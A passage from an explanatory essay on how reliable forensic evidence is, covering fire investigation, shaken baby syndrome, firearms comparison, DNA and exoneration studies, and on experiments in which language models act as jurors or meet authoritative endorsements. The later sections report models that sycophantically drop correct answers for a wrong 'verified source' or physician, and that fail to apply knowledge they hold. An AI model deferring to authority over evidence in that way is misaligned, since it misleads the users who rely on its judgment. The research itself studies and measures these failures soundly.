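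Blind guessing would have produced about 13 correct answers per room. If all 53 investigators had guessed independently, three or fewer would have been right about once in 4,000 attempts. They did worse than chance because many applied the same rule, which led away from the origin in these rooms. This is an example of correlated error, in which many judges make the same mistake because they rely on the same assumption, data or model. A second opinion from the same class would have increased confidence but added almost no accuracy.

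The exercise doesn't give an error rate for real investigations. Participants looked only briefly, could not clear debris and had no witnesses to interview. The instructors had also designed the fires to demonstrate the effects of ventilation. Carman also cites instructors on a federal course who recalled that fewer than 10 percent of each class found the origin in a similar exercise, but nobody kept written records.

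Courts had relied on such readings in the most serious cases. Texas executed Cameron Todd Willingham in 2004 for a house fire that killed his three children. Investigators had testified that only a liquid accelerant could have caused the burn patterns and the heat of the fire.

The missing knowledge about fire already existed, unlike data on how common hair features are. Fire scientists had studied ventilation for decades, and Carman describes its effects as well understood among them, but investigators' reference books mentioned the link to burn patterns only briefly. An AI adviser has read both literatures and could have noticed the conflict, but only if it looked beyond the field the question seemed to belong to.

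### Shaken baby syndrome: a dispute over circular tests

In 1971 the British neurosurgeon Norman Guthkelch proposed that shaking could cause bleeding around a baby's brain even without signs of a blow. Doctors came to associate violent shaking with three findings, often called the triad: bleeding in and around the eyes, bleeding between the skull and the brain, and brain swelling. Weill-Greenberg (2026), in *Shaken Baby Syndrome Has Been Largely Debunked. Courts Are Still Catching Up*, lists other possible causes, including strokes, short falls, seizures and disease.

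To find out how well the triad detects shaking, researchers need a group of children they know were shaken. They can't shake children in an experiment, and few people see a child being shaken. Many studies have therefore counted a child as abused when a hospital team had diagnosed abuse. Critics object that this is circular, because if the team diagnosed abuse after seeing the triad, the study will find the triad in almost every child it counts as abused, whatever caused it. Sweden's agency for health technology assessment reviewed the literature in 2016 and found too little evidence to judge how accurate the triad was. It rated none of the studies as high quality.

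Confessions provide a partial check on the diagnosis because they don't come directly from it. But they aren't fully independent of it, because a parent may confess after the police say that doctors have already proved the abuse.

The American Academy of Pediatrics, which has recommended the broader term "abusive head trauma" since 2009, rejects this account of how its members work. In a 2018 consensus statement that the academy supported, specialists argued that doctors do not diagnose abuse from the triad alone, but also consider fractures, bruises and whether the carer's story fits the injuries, and test for diseases that could explain the findings. The specialists described the controversy as largely a product of the courtroom. Paediatricians must also consider the opposite error, because a missed diagnosis can send a baby home to the person who caused the injury.

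The paediatricians' reply is strong in cases where the child has unexplained broken ribs. It does little to justify a conviction that rested on the triad alone, and a study is still circular if the diagnosing team had also used the additional signs.

Courts have moved towards the critics. In October 2025, Texas's highest criminal court halted the execution of Robert Roberson, who was convicted of killing his two-year-old daughter, and sent the case back to a trial court. In November, the New Jersey Supreme Court barred testimony that shaking alone had caused the children's injuries in two cases, because the state had not shown that specialists in biomechanics accepted the theory. Much as under *Frye*, the outcome depended on whether the relevant field included anyone besides doctors.

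Ontario's top court went further on September 29, 2026. CP24's *Woman sobs as she is acquitted in infant son's death* (2026) reports that the court acquitted Jennifer Gaskin of the manslaughter of her infant son and called shaken baby syndrome "discredited". An international panel had found that the brain damage the original experts took for bruising was caused by strokes. Three other experts thought the boy, who was born prematurely, could have died of sudden unexpected infant death, but could not rule out an inflicted injury.

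The National Registry of Exonerations lists 44 people cleared in shaken baby cases, according to Weill-Greenberg. The claim that the triad by itself proves shaking can fairly be called debunked, but the rulings don't reject the claim that shaking can injure a baby. An adviser that treats these as a single claim will be wrong whether it accepts or rejects it.

### Firearms: one experiment, three error rates

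Firearms examiners compare the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. By 2016 they had many studies to cite, most with very low error rates. In PCAST's tally, four studies with the lenient closed-set design together gave about one false match in 5,100, while a study with a partly open design gave one in 49.

PCAST accepted only one experiment as suitable, a 2014 study of cartridge cases by the Ames Laboratory. In that study, 218 examiners made 2,178 comparisons between cases from different guns. They correctly excluded 1,421, wrongly called 22 a match, and answered "inconclusive" for the other 735. The false positive rate depends on how one counts the inconclusive answers.

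| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable | 22 ÷ 2,178 | 1.0% (1 in 99) |
| Leave them out | 22 ÷ 1,443 | 1.5% (1 in 66) |
| Count them as errors | 757 ÷ 2,178 | 34.8% (about 1 in 3) |

PCAST left out inconclusive answers because a jury normally hears from an examiner who has reached a definite conclusion. There were 22 errors among the 1,443 definite answers, and after allowing for chance, PCAST found that the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.2 percent, or 1 in 46. Five examiners made 20 of the 22 errors, so the average error rate doesn't describe the typical examiner or the worst ones.

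Each way of scoring "inconclusive" answers has a defence. Some marks carry too little information, and "inconclusive" is the right answer for them. But examiners who know they are being tested can also use it to avoid hard questions without penalty. If the same examiners would declare a match in casework, where a detective is waiting for a result, the study understates the real error rate. Counting every inconclusive answer as an error overstates it, because an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has not accused anyone.

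Later experiments produced similar results and led to the same argument about how to count inconclusive answers. A larger study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory reported false positive rates of about 0.7 percent for bullets and 0.9 percent for cartridge cases, without counting inconclusive answers as errors. In 2023, Guyll and colleagues tested 228 examiners on cartridge cases. More than 99 percent of the definite answers were correct, but with inconclusive answers included in the total, examiners correctly excluded only 63.5 percent of the pairs fired from different guns.

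They also answered "inconclusive" about six times as often when the guns were different as when they were the same. An inconclusive result in that experiment therefore favored the suspect, with a likelihood ratio of about six, although a jury would probably take it as neutral. Rosenblum, Chin and colleagues (2024) dispute the study's statistical analysis in *Misuse of statistical method results in highly biased interpretation of forensic evidence*.

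Other critics doubt that any of these experiments can supply an error rate. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) reports that participating examiners are not a representative sample and that many leave items unanswered. If less able examiners are more likely to stay away or skip items, the published error rates will be too low. Cuellar, Vanderplas and Luby (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, conclude that the existing studies cannot establish the method's validity. Even flawed studies rule out the worst possibilities, though, because examiners with no skill could not get 99 percent of their definite answers right. It would therefore be too harsh to dismiss such studies as useful only for planning, although Chin, Growns and colleagues observe in *Towards cumulative forensic science* that readers could take the critics'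 conclusion that way.

The method's defenders dispute PCAST's standard. The Department of Justice denies PCAST's claim that pattern comparison belongs to metrology, the science of measurement. The OSAC Firearms and Toolmarks Subcommittee, a group of practitioners, objects in its *Response to the PCAST Call for Additional References* that PCAST set aside two studies because it could not calculate a false positive rate from them. Those studies may show that examiners have skill, but they don't measure how often examiners would match an innocent person's gun. When PCAST asked the Justice Department for further suitable studies, the department said it had none to add.

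A more promising defence is that laboratories have a second examiner verify a match. If two examiners erred independently 1.5 percent of the time, both would be wrong about once in 4,300 comparisons. Their errors are independent only if the second examiner doesn't know the first one's answer and the two don't share a misleading rule of the kind the 53 fire investigators shared. The same conditions apply when someone asks a second AI model to check the first.

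The fairest summary for a user with an actual case is probably that trained examiners do far better than chance, that about 1 to 2 percent of their definite answers in the best-known test were wrong when the samples came from different guns, and that the error rate in casework could be much higher.

### Why DNA held up

DNA analysis was fallible when it came into the same courts in the late 1980s, although many people called it infallible. According to PCAST, the early laboratories had no validated procedures for describing a DNA pattern, deciding when two patterns matched, or calculating how often a match would arise by chance. Hair and bite mark comparison had roughly the same gaps and never closed them.

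In 1989 a New York court refused to admit DNA evidence. Scientists from inside and outside forensics then worked together on reliable procedures, and within a few years the analysis of DNA from a single person had become the standard for judging other forensic methods. The court's refusal probably helped DNA analysis improve. Courts that admitted bite-mark and hair comparisons removed much of the incentive to do similar work on those methods.

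DNA analysis also had an advantage that no reform could have given to bite-mark analysis. Population databases record how common each genetic variant is, so an analyst can calculate the probability of a chance match. Nobody has comparable records of tooth positions or hair features. Each step of DNA analysis also follows a written protocol, so researchers can test the steps one at a time.

DNA analysis still goes wrong in practice. Laboratories can swap or contaminate samples, and these mistakes are much more likely than a chance match between two people's profiles. A method that works on one kind of sample also doesn't necessarily work on others, and PCAST had doubts about DNA analysis of complex mixtures. An adviser should therefore often assess particular uses of a method rather than trust or distrust a whole field.

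### Counting errors among the wrongly convicted

It would be convenient to rank these methods by how often they fail. The National Institute of Justice's *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023) seems to offer such a ranking. It describes work by John Morgan, an independent research consultant, who examined 732 exoneration cases with 1,391 forensic examinations. For each discipline, he calculated the share of examinations with an incorrect identification or classification:

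| Discipline | Examinations | Share with an incorrect identification or classification |
|---|---|---|
| Seized drugs | 130 | 100% |
| Bite marks | 44 | 73% |
| Fire scenes | 45 | 38% |
| Firearms | 66 | 26% |
| Child physical abuse | 60 | 22% |
| Hair | 143 | 20% |
| Fingerprints | 87 | 18% |
| DNA | 64 | 14% |

These figures are not error rates for casework, because Morgan drew his cases from exonerations that a registry had already associated with false or misleading forensic evidence. The sample leaves out the far larger number of cases in which the evidence was right, as well as errors that nobody has discovered. The first row, for example, doesn't mean that drug tests are always wrong, and 129 of its 130 errors came from kits that police use in the field, not from a laboratory. The DNA figure comes mostly from early methods and from mixtures. Because of how the cases were selected,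 the table also can't show that firearms comparison is less accurate than hair comparison.

A careless adviser could quote any of three figures as "the error rate" for hair comparison, though none is the false positive rate: the 96 percent of trials with an overstatement, the 11 percent of matches that DNA contradicted, and the 20 percent figure for examinations in a sample of known injustices.

In Morgan's analysis, almost all the fingerprint errors involved fraud or uncertified examiners who had clearly broken basic rules, but most of the erroneous hair testimony conformed to the standards of the time. An adviser that knew the field's standards could have caught the fingerprint examiners, but it would have approved most of the erroneous hair testimony.

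### How long correction took

The dates below are approximate because methods spread gradually and some corrections were only partial. The starting date for bullet lead is the earliest year covered by the FBI's notices to agencies that had received positive reports (Associated Press, 2005). Hair comparison could be dated from 1882, when an American court first wrote about it, or from the 1970s, when it became common.

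| Method | Type of failure | First use | Official correction or limit | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet lead | Accurate measurement, unsupported inference | 1966 | 2005: FBI ends testing | 39 |
| Hair | Witnesses overstated what a similarity proves | 1882, common from the 1970s | 2015: FBI review | 133, or about 40 |
| Fire patterns | False rules of thumb | No clear date | Gradual, from the early 1990s | Unknown |
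| Shaken baby syndrome | Disputed: possibly circular validation | 1971 | Court rulings in 2025 and 2026; paediatric bodies still defend the diagnosis | 54 to the first of these rulings |
| Firearms | Disputed: uncertain error rate | 1920s | 2016: PCAST report | About 90 |
| DNA from one person | Unvalidated early procedures, since repaired | Late 1980s | 1989 exclusion, then new standards | A few |

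## How does a language model judge a forensic expert's testimony?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on firearms comparison. In *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to act as a juror in a short criminal case. When GPT-4o was told only that the expert had found a match, it convicted about half the time, nearly as often as human mock jurors had in the same case (50.4 percent). Across all runs it convicted only 9.4 percent of the time, but three quarters of those runs included strong criticism of the expert's method, which the human jurors almost certainly never saw. The low overall rate therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o is more sceptical of weak forensic evidence than people are.

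### One robbery, seven conclusions

The case came from *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020). A masked man fires a gun into the floor during a failed convenience store robbery. Two days later, police stop the defendant in a routine traffic check and confiscate a 9 mm handgun. The only witness to testify is a firearms examiner with 12 years at the state crime laboratory, who compared the bullet from the store with bullets test-fired from that gun.

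The examiner describes the same procedure every time and then gives one of seven conclusions:

- **Inconclusive:** the marks do not agree enough to decide.
- **Cannot be excluded:** some marks agree, and the defendant's gun cannot be excluded as the source.
- **Simple identification:** the defendant's gun fired the bullet.
- **Ballistic certainty:** the same, "to a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty".
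- **More likely than not:** an identification, which the examiner explains as meaning that the bullet more likely than not came from the gun.
- **Complete agreement:** the marks are consistent with the defendant's gun, and the class characteristics agree completely. (These are features such as calibre and direction of twist, which many guns share.)
- **Department of Justice:** the bullets came from the same source, and the examiner would not expect to find the same combination of agreement in another source.

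Judges and the Justice Department introduced several of these wordings to stop examiners from claiming too much.

Pompedda and colleagues also had a defence lawyer cross-examine the expert in half of the runs. The cross-examination showed that the comparison depended on personal judgment, that no formal rule defined a match, and that the expert had dismissed some differences between the bullets as "not meaningful". The expert also claimed an error rate of zero and did not know about the PCAST report. Separately, in half of the runs, the model first read material from that report, including its upper estimate of the false positive rate.

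Two options for the cross-examination, two for the report and seven conclusions make 28 combinations. The researchers ran each one 200 times, for 5,600 responses. Every run was a new conversation, so the model could not draw on its earlier answers. Each time, the model gave a verdict under the usual instruction about reasonable doubt, a probability that the defendant had fired the gun, and six ratings of how credible the firearms evidence was.

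### Where the convictions came from

GPT-4o returned 525 guilty verdicts, 524 in runs without the report and 1 in a run with it. Of the same 525 verdicts, 521 came from runs without cross-examination and 4 from runs with it.

Each of these comparisons averages over the other condition. The researchers had planned to analyse all three factors together, but so many combinations produced no convictions that their regression became unstable. The paper's main tables therefore cover one or two factors at a time. A reader can still work out the missing numbers. Under the Department of Justice wording, none of the 152 guilty verdicts came from runs with the report, and none came from runs with cross-examination, so all of them came from the 200 runs with neither, a conviction rate of 76 percent.

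The same reasoning works for the other wordings. In the table below, the baseline runs are those with neither the report nor the cross-examination.

| Expert's conclusion | GPT-4o, all 800 runs | GPT-4o, 200 baseline runs | Human jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Cannot be excluded | 0.3% | 0.5% | 39% |
| Simple identification | 12% | 49% | 61% |
| Ballistic certainty | 19% | about 73% | 55% |
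| More likely than not | 10% | 38% | 60% |
| Complete agreement | 6% | 24% | 55% |
| Department of Justice | 19% | 76% | 62% |

The human figures are best compared with the baseline runs. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier ran two studies. In the first, 1,420 people each read one of the seven conclusions. Only the second, which had 1,260 participants and three conclusions, included the cross-examination. The 715 human convictions that Pompedda and colleagues report are 50.4 percent of 1,420, so they almost certainly come from people who saw no cross-examination.

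On this basis, GPT-4o convicted in 52 percent of the runs in which the expert reported some kind of match, compared with 59 percent for human jurors. When the expert used the Department of Justice wording, however, GPT-4o convicted more often than the jurors did. It did clearly better than they did when the expert reached no conclusion, because it never convicted, while about a fifth of the jurors did.

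A model can produce totals similar to jurors' without reasoning as they do. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell ran mock trials involving redacted confessions and found that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini repeatedly failed to interpret evidence as real jurors do.

### Confident wording and weak evidence

People convicted at similar rates, between 55 and 62 percent, under all five match wordings. GPT-4o's baseline conviction rate ranged from 24 to 76 percent. Pompedda and colleagues count this in the model's favour because it suggests the model can distinguish between levels of certainty.

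They have a point about two of the wordings. "Complete agreement" is a weaker claim than an identification, because many guns share the same class characteristics. "More likely than not" could mean 51 percent, which is far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. GPT-4o convicted less often than people did with both wordings, but 38 percent is still far too often for evidence that might be little better than chance.

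The other differences are less impressive. Adding "to a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" raised the conviction rate from 49 to about 73 percent, and the Department of Justice wording raised it to 76 percent, although the examiner had compared the same bullets in the same way. The researchers had predicted that both phrases would lower the rate. Confident wording would be informative if examiners chose it according to the strength of the marks, but when a court or a department prescribes the wording, it mostly reflects whose rules the examiner was following. An adviser that responded to such wording as GPT-4o did would rate the same evidence differently depending on where the expert testified.

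### What a verdict leaves out

The case is invented, so it has no correct verdict, but a rough calculation shows how much the match is worth. Suppose a juror thinks, before hearing the examiner, that there is a 1 in 100 chance that this man was the robber. The Ames Laboratory's 2014 study gave a false positive rate of about 1 in 66 for definite answers. If examiners never missed a true match, the likelihood ratio would be about 66, and the chance that he was the robber would rise to

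66 ÷ (66 + 99) = 40 percent

A starting probability of 1 in 10 would rise to 88 percent. A juror would need a good deal of other evidence to be sure, and this case has hardly any. Acquittal is therefore easy to defend, and both the human jurors and the baseline model probably convicted too readily.

A verdict also depends on both how likely a juror thinks the defendant is to be guilty and how sure the juror has to be to convict. GPT-4o's probability estimates differed from people's much less than its verdicts did. Under the Department of Justice wording, its average estimate that the defendant had fired the gun was 63 percent, compared with 69 percent for people. That average covers all 800 runs, so even if the 200 baseline runs had all answered 100 percent, the other 600 must have averaged at least 50 percent, yet none of them ended in a conviction. A moderate drop in the model's estimates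 could therefore have reduced the conviction rate from 76 percent to zero, if the drop took most runs below the level at which the model was willing to convict.

Sun, Zappala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, found the same gap in a sexual assault case. Their three models, including GPT-4o, put the probability of guilt at 64 percent on average, compared with 59 percent for people. But the models convicted in only 21 percent of runs, while people convicted 49 percent of the time. The models apparently set a higher bar for conviction, since they were no more doubtful about the evidence than people were. When a lawyer asks an AI adviser how strong a firearms match is, the useful part of the answer is the probability, and a low conviction rate is little help in judging whether that probability is right.

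### Did the model weigh the cross-examination?

Without the report, cross-examination cut GPT-4o's convictions from about 520 in 1,400 runs to 3 or 4. Human jurors did not consistently discount the examiner's conclusion after hearing cross-examination. However, *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination* (Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich) found that most participants convicted on a firearms examiner's unchallenged testimony, and that significantly fewer convicted when the defence called its own expert.

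Pompedda and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that the model took the method's limitations into account. But the cross-examination always came after the testimony, so a model that sided with whichever argument it read last would have produced much the same numbers. The cross-examination was also always good. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a judge must be open to persuasion without letting the more skilful advocate decide the case. To measure this, they have advocates of varying quality argue the same hard legal questions before a model, and vary the order of the arguments. A similar control for the firearm experiment would be a fluent cross-examination that made only bad points.

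One result suggests that GPT-4o was weighing the criticism. When the examiner's finding was inconclusive, cross-examination raised the model's estimate of the probability that the defendant had fired the gun. This makes sense, because if an examiner is unreliable, their failure to find a match is weaker evidence of innocence. A model that simply favoured the defence after reading a defence lawyer's questions would have lowered its estimate.

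### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

By 2024, PCAST's report criticizing firearms comparison had been public for eight years, and Pompedda and colleagues think GPT-4o's training data probably included it or similar material. They were somewhat surprised that the model gave guilty verdicts so often without a reminder of the criticism. Either the model had not learned the criticism, or it had learned it and did not apply it.

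The researchers wrote 90 true-or-false questions about the report's content. Without the report, GPT-4o answered 55.6 percent correctly, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With the report in its prompt, it answered 93.3 percent correctly. Santtila says in the University of Reading's press release about the study, *AI shows promise in evaluating complex forensic evidence* (2025), that this confirmed standard models lacked the detailed forensic knowledge.

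That may be true of the details, but a juror does not need them. Someone can know that firearms examiners have no agreed rule for declaring a match without remembering how many studies PCAST accepted. GPT-4o also had the report when it scored 93.3 percent, so the score mostly measures reading. It would have been more informative to ask it, without the report, whether researchers had properly validated firearms comparison. If it had listed the main criticisms and then convicted anyway, missing knowledge could not have explained the verdict.

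Other experiments show that models do sometimes fail to use what they know. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, reports that in 3.1 to 9.1 percent of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. Sun and colleagues saw something similar in their jurors. The models agreed strongly that reporting a sexual assault has become easier, but this belief had no detectable effect on how they treated a long delay in reporting. (Their answers hardly varied, so an effect would have been difficult to detect.)

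Unused knowledge could have played a larger part in the firearm experiment. The researchers asked GPT-4o for a verdict and a set of ratings in a fixed format without first asking it to reason about the method, so it may never have written anything in which the criticism could come up. A model that lacks the knowledge needs a document that supplies it, while one that has the knowledge but isn't using it may only need the right question.

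### Deference to a different authority

The runs with the PCAST report also used a different prompt. The ordinary prompt described GPT-4o as a juror, while this one described it as an expert juror and added, "Your expertise is based on the also attached report on forensic science." A model that follows instructions would adopt the report's position however strong or weak the report's reasoning was. The single conviction in 2,800 runs may therefore show only that the model deferred to PCAST instead of the examiner.

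Deferring to PCAST was probably an improvement here, but the same habit would not help a user whose adviser had retrieved a worse report. Two further conditions would have helped to tell understanding from obedience:

- **A report that defends firearms comparison.** If GPT-4o had followed it just as closely, the quality of PCAST's argument could not explain the result.
- **The same PCAST report with a different kind of evidence.** PCAST considers the analysis of DNA from a single person valid. A model that had understood the report would give such a match much more weight than a firearms match, while one that had picked up only a general suspicion of forensic experts would discount both.

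The experiment is narrow in other ways too. Its 200 runs are repeated samples from one model reading one text, so they aren't equivalent to the views of 200 jurors. They measure how much GPT-4o's answer to that text varies, but not how it would judge a different case. The materials left out the opening and closing statements and anything else that might have pointed towards or away from the defendant.

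### Newer models

The firearm experiment used GPT-4o, and nobody appears to have repeated it with a model from 2025 or 2026. In the nearest recent work, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter*, Wu (2026) gave 500 invented criminal cases to 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and had each model play 12 jurors with different political views. Adding a statement by the defendant did not change the verdict's severity in 68 to 86 percent of decisions, depending on the model. On average, the statement made Gemini 3 Flash more lenient and Qwen3 harsher, so results from one model are a poor guide to another, even on the direction of an effect. Wu did not test how the models respond when a lawyer challenges a forensic expert's method.

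In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The model applied precedent correctly and was not influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, although the judges had been. Appeals judges should normally follow precedent, but courts also came to rely on bite mark comparison by following it, so a model that applies precedent well could still repeat earlier courts' errors.

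Pompedda and colleagues have put their materials and prompts online, so it would be fairly easy to rerun the experiment on a current model. The baseline runs would be the most informative to repeat, because they most resemble someone pasting an expert's conclusion into a chat window and asking how much weight to give it.

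## Do language models believe a claim because its source sounds authoritative?

Many do, at least in that they abandon a correct answer when a physician or a "verified source" endorses a wrong one. In two experiments from 2026, researchers tested for authority bias, the tendency to give a claim more weight than its evidence warrants because its source sounds authoritative. They kept the question and the wrong answer fixed and changed only who endorsed it. This isolated the source's effect more cleanly than the AI juror's verdicts, which also depended on the rest of the case.

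### From first-year student to physician

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 small and medium-sized open models multiple-choice questions from four datasets, one of algebra, one of law exams and two of medical exams. Each question came in nine versions. One had no endorsement. The other eight each included a single line reporting which option a person of a certain rank thought was correct, without giving the person's reasons. The endorsed option was correct in four of these versions and wrong in four. The medical ranks ran from first-year student to board-certified physician.

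The clearest results come from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on one of the medical datasets. Without an endorsement, it answered 54.3 percent of the questions correctly.

| Endorser | Wrong endorsement: change in accuracy (points) | Wrong endorsement: change in entropy | Correct endorsement: change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −1.9 | +0.131 | −12.7 |
| Third-year medical student | −3.3 | +0.110 | −4.9 |
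| Chief medical resident | −9.3 | +0.109 | +11.6 |
| Board-certified physician | −35.6 | −0.261 | +38.1 |

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the answer options, so lower entropy means more confidence. DeepSeek-R1 became less confident when a student or resident endorsed a wrong answer, but more confident when a physician did. Its accuracy was lowest when the physician endorsed a wrong answer, falling to 18.7 percent, which is worse than guessing among four options.

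The last column shows the opposite error. When a first-year medical student endorsed the correct answer, accuracy fell by 12.7 points, as though the endorsement were evidence against it. Such students probably do better than chance, so their endorsement should count as at least weak evidence for an answer.

Other results are less consistent. In algebra, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell 21 points when a high school student endorsed a wrong answer and 23 when a professor did, so the endorser's rank hardly mattered. One Qwen model became 22 points more accurate after a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer. Its score without an endorsement was barely above guessing, so this baseline may not have measured its ability.

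Mammen and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason are about as susceptible as other models. Their method can't really show this, because they read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, without letting the models reason first. In a later paper, *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), two of the same researchers let models write out their reasoning, but this did not reliably help. In one example, Gemma-2 correctly worked out that a diabetic patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, then chose the physician's option, in which bicarbonate was high.

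### A note from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested eight models, including three commercial ones, on trivia questions with two options. They asked each question first on its own, then again with a note that began "According to the verified source, the answer is" and named the wrong option. Their flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that changed to the wrong option.

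| Model | Flip rate | Effect of a self-described expert user, relative to the note |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 1% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 82.9% | 75% |
| OLMo-2 | 82.8% | About the same |
| GPT-OSS | 65.4% | 26% |
| Gemma-4 | 62.9% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 44.9% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | Neither had an effect |

Gemini's result shows that a model can resist such notes, but not whether Gemini judges sources well or ignores them all. Without a note, Gemini got only about 3 percent of the questions wrong, so a correct note had almost no room to help.

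In all five open models, notes hedged with "One source suggests" flipped the fewest answers, and notes citing a verified source flipped the most. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13 percent of the time after the hedged note, 21 percent after an assertive note that named no source, and 66 to 67 percent after notes that cited a verified one.

Switching can be correct, though. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus and not Saturn, and that verified sources are right 95 percent of the time. If a verified source says Saturn, the likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 5 = 19. This moves the odds from 9:1 for Uranus to 19:9 for Saturn, so the model should switch. If it had been 99.9 percent sure, it should have kept its answer.

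The flip rate counts reasonable switches along with unreasonable ones, so it overstates the bias by an unknown amount. But some flips are hard to justify. After a wrong note, Qwen3.5 gave the third colour of the Hungarian flag as blue, and OLMo-3.1 answered that humans have 22 ribs.

### The user who claims to be an expert

Kumar and Chopra also had the user endorse the same wrong answers, with the words "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is". In Grok-4.20, the verified source's endorsement raised the share of wrong answers by 79.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the user's. In GPT-5.4, the source's endorsement raised the share by 34.5 points, while the user's lowered it slightly.

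These two endorsements differ in more than the speaker. The user's endorsement sounds less certain and comes after the question, while the note comes before it. In a stricter version of the test, the prompt attributed the same sentence to either a verified expert source or the user. The source still had more influence on all three models tested this way, by 20, 34 and 50 points, but the gap was about two fifths smaller than when the wordings differed.

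A model has some reason to discount a stranger's claim to be an expert, since anyone can type it. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that a user's stated level of expertise hardly affects how often models agree, whereas first-person phrases such as "I believe" do affect it. But anyone can type "verified" too, and Kumar and Chopra's prompts contained no evidence that anyone had verified anything.

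### Finding a direction for authority and removing it

At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers. Mathematically, such a list is an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Kumar and Chopra looked for the direction in which a source's endorsement moves that arrow:

1. They ran the same questions with no note, with a note endorsing the correct answer, and with a note endorsing the wrong one. Each time they recorded the arrow at one chosen layer and position.
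2. They averaged the recordings for each version and called the averages μ_N, μ_C and μ_W.
3. They added the two shifts that the notes had caused, (μ_C − μ_N) + (μ_W − μ_N), and scaled the sum to length 1. Including the correct notes keeps the result from simply meaning "wrong answer".
4. They subtracted any overlap with the direction that represents the model's ordinary assistant persona, and rescaled the rest to length 1. This gives v.

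To remove the direction, they intervened while the model was processing a question with a wrong note:

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

Here h is the model's arrow before the intervention and h′ is the arrow after it. The dot product h·v is the length of h along v, so (h·v)v is the part of h that points in the authority direction. The strength α sets how much of that part to subtract, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 1), then h·v = 4, and setting α = 1 gives h′ = (3, 0).

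Step 3 compares having a note with having none, so v partly represents the presence of any endorsement, however authoritative. The table shows how often each model gave the endorsed wrong answer before and after removal, on trivia and on questions about everyday physical tasks. The last two columns give the change in accuracy on ordinary tests without misleading notes.

| Model | Wrong answers, trivia | Wrong answers, physical tasks | General knowledge (points) | Maths (points) |
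|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 42.7% → 5.2% | 57.3% → 4.5% | −1.1 | −4.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 59.9% → 44.0% | 87.6% → 73.0% | −1.9 | +0.5 |
| OLMo-3.1 | 83.4% → 64.0% | 96.2% → 78.0% | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| OLMo-2 | 82.8% → 53.3% | 89.0% → 66.5% | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4 | 58.7% → 55.8% | 97.7% → 97.1% | +0.1 | −1.5 |

Removal nearly eliminated the problem in Qwen3.5, helped moderately in three models and did almost nothing in Gemma-4. Some of the moderate gains may be overstated. One OLMo-3.1 answer still gave Barack Obama's birth year as 1959, but the scoring software counted it as corrected because the model had added the right year at the end.

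No change in general ability was statistically detectable, but each model was tested on only 300 knowledge questions and 200 maths problems, so real losses of 6 to 14 points could have gone unnoticed.

Joswin and colleagues got a different result when they tried to produce deference by adding a direction. A direction computed for a single question flipped 63 to 82 percent of the answers, but an average over many questions flipped at most 7 percent, possibly because the questions had four options. Averaging would cancel the information about which option the physician had endorsed and keep only the information that someone had endorsed an option. Removing that shared part could still weaken deference, even though adding it does not specify an answer.

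### Would training against sycophancy fix this?

Developers can train a model against sycophancy with examples in which a user disagrees and the model should keep its correct answer. A model could learn from these examples to discount what users say without learning anything about documents. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 behave as if this had happened, since they resist the self-described expert but follow the note.

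Kumar and Chopra also found that the models process endorsements from sources and users partly separately. They fitted one direction in the models' activations to the source's endorsement and another to the user's, and removed each in turn. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 points and with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user direction cut agreement with a wrong source by 11 points and with a wrong user by 42. GPT-OSS showed a similar pattern. The separation was only one-way in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did.

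Other evidence suggests that models' tendencies to follow users and to follow authoritative sources are closely linked. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopted an answer from a user and from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78 percent of the time and the source 98 percent. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21 percent of the time and the source 27 percent. Instructions that warned models only about users' claims also made them less willing to follow sources.

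These findings are compatible if models have a strong general tendency to accept claims in a prompt, plus a weaker one that depends on the speaker. Kumar and Chopra interpret their results roughly this way. The source and user directions nearly coincide, with cosines of at least 0.90 in these three models (1 would mean identical directions). Training that weakens the general tendency should reduce deference to both users and sources, while training that only teaches a model to discount users would leave deference to sources in place.

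### What a model loses when it defers less

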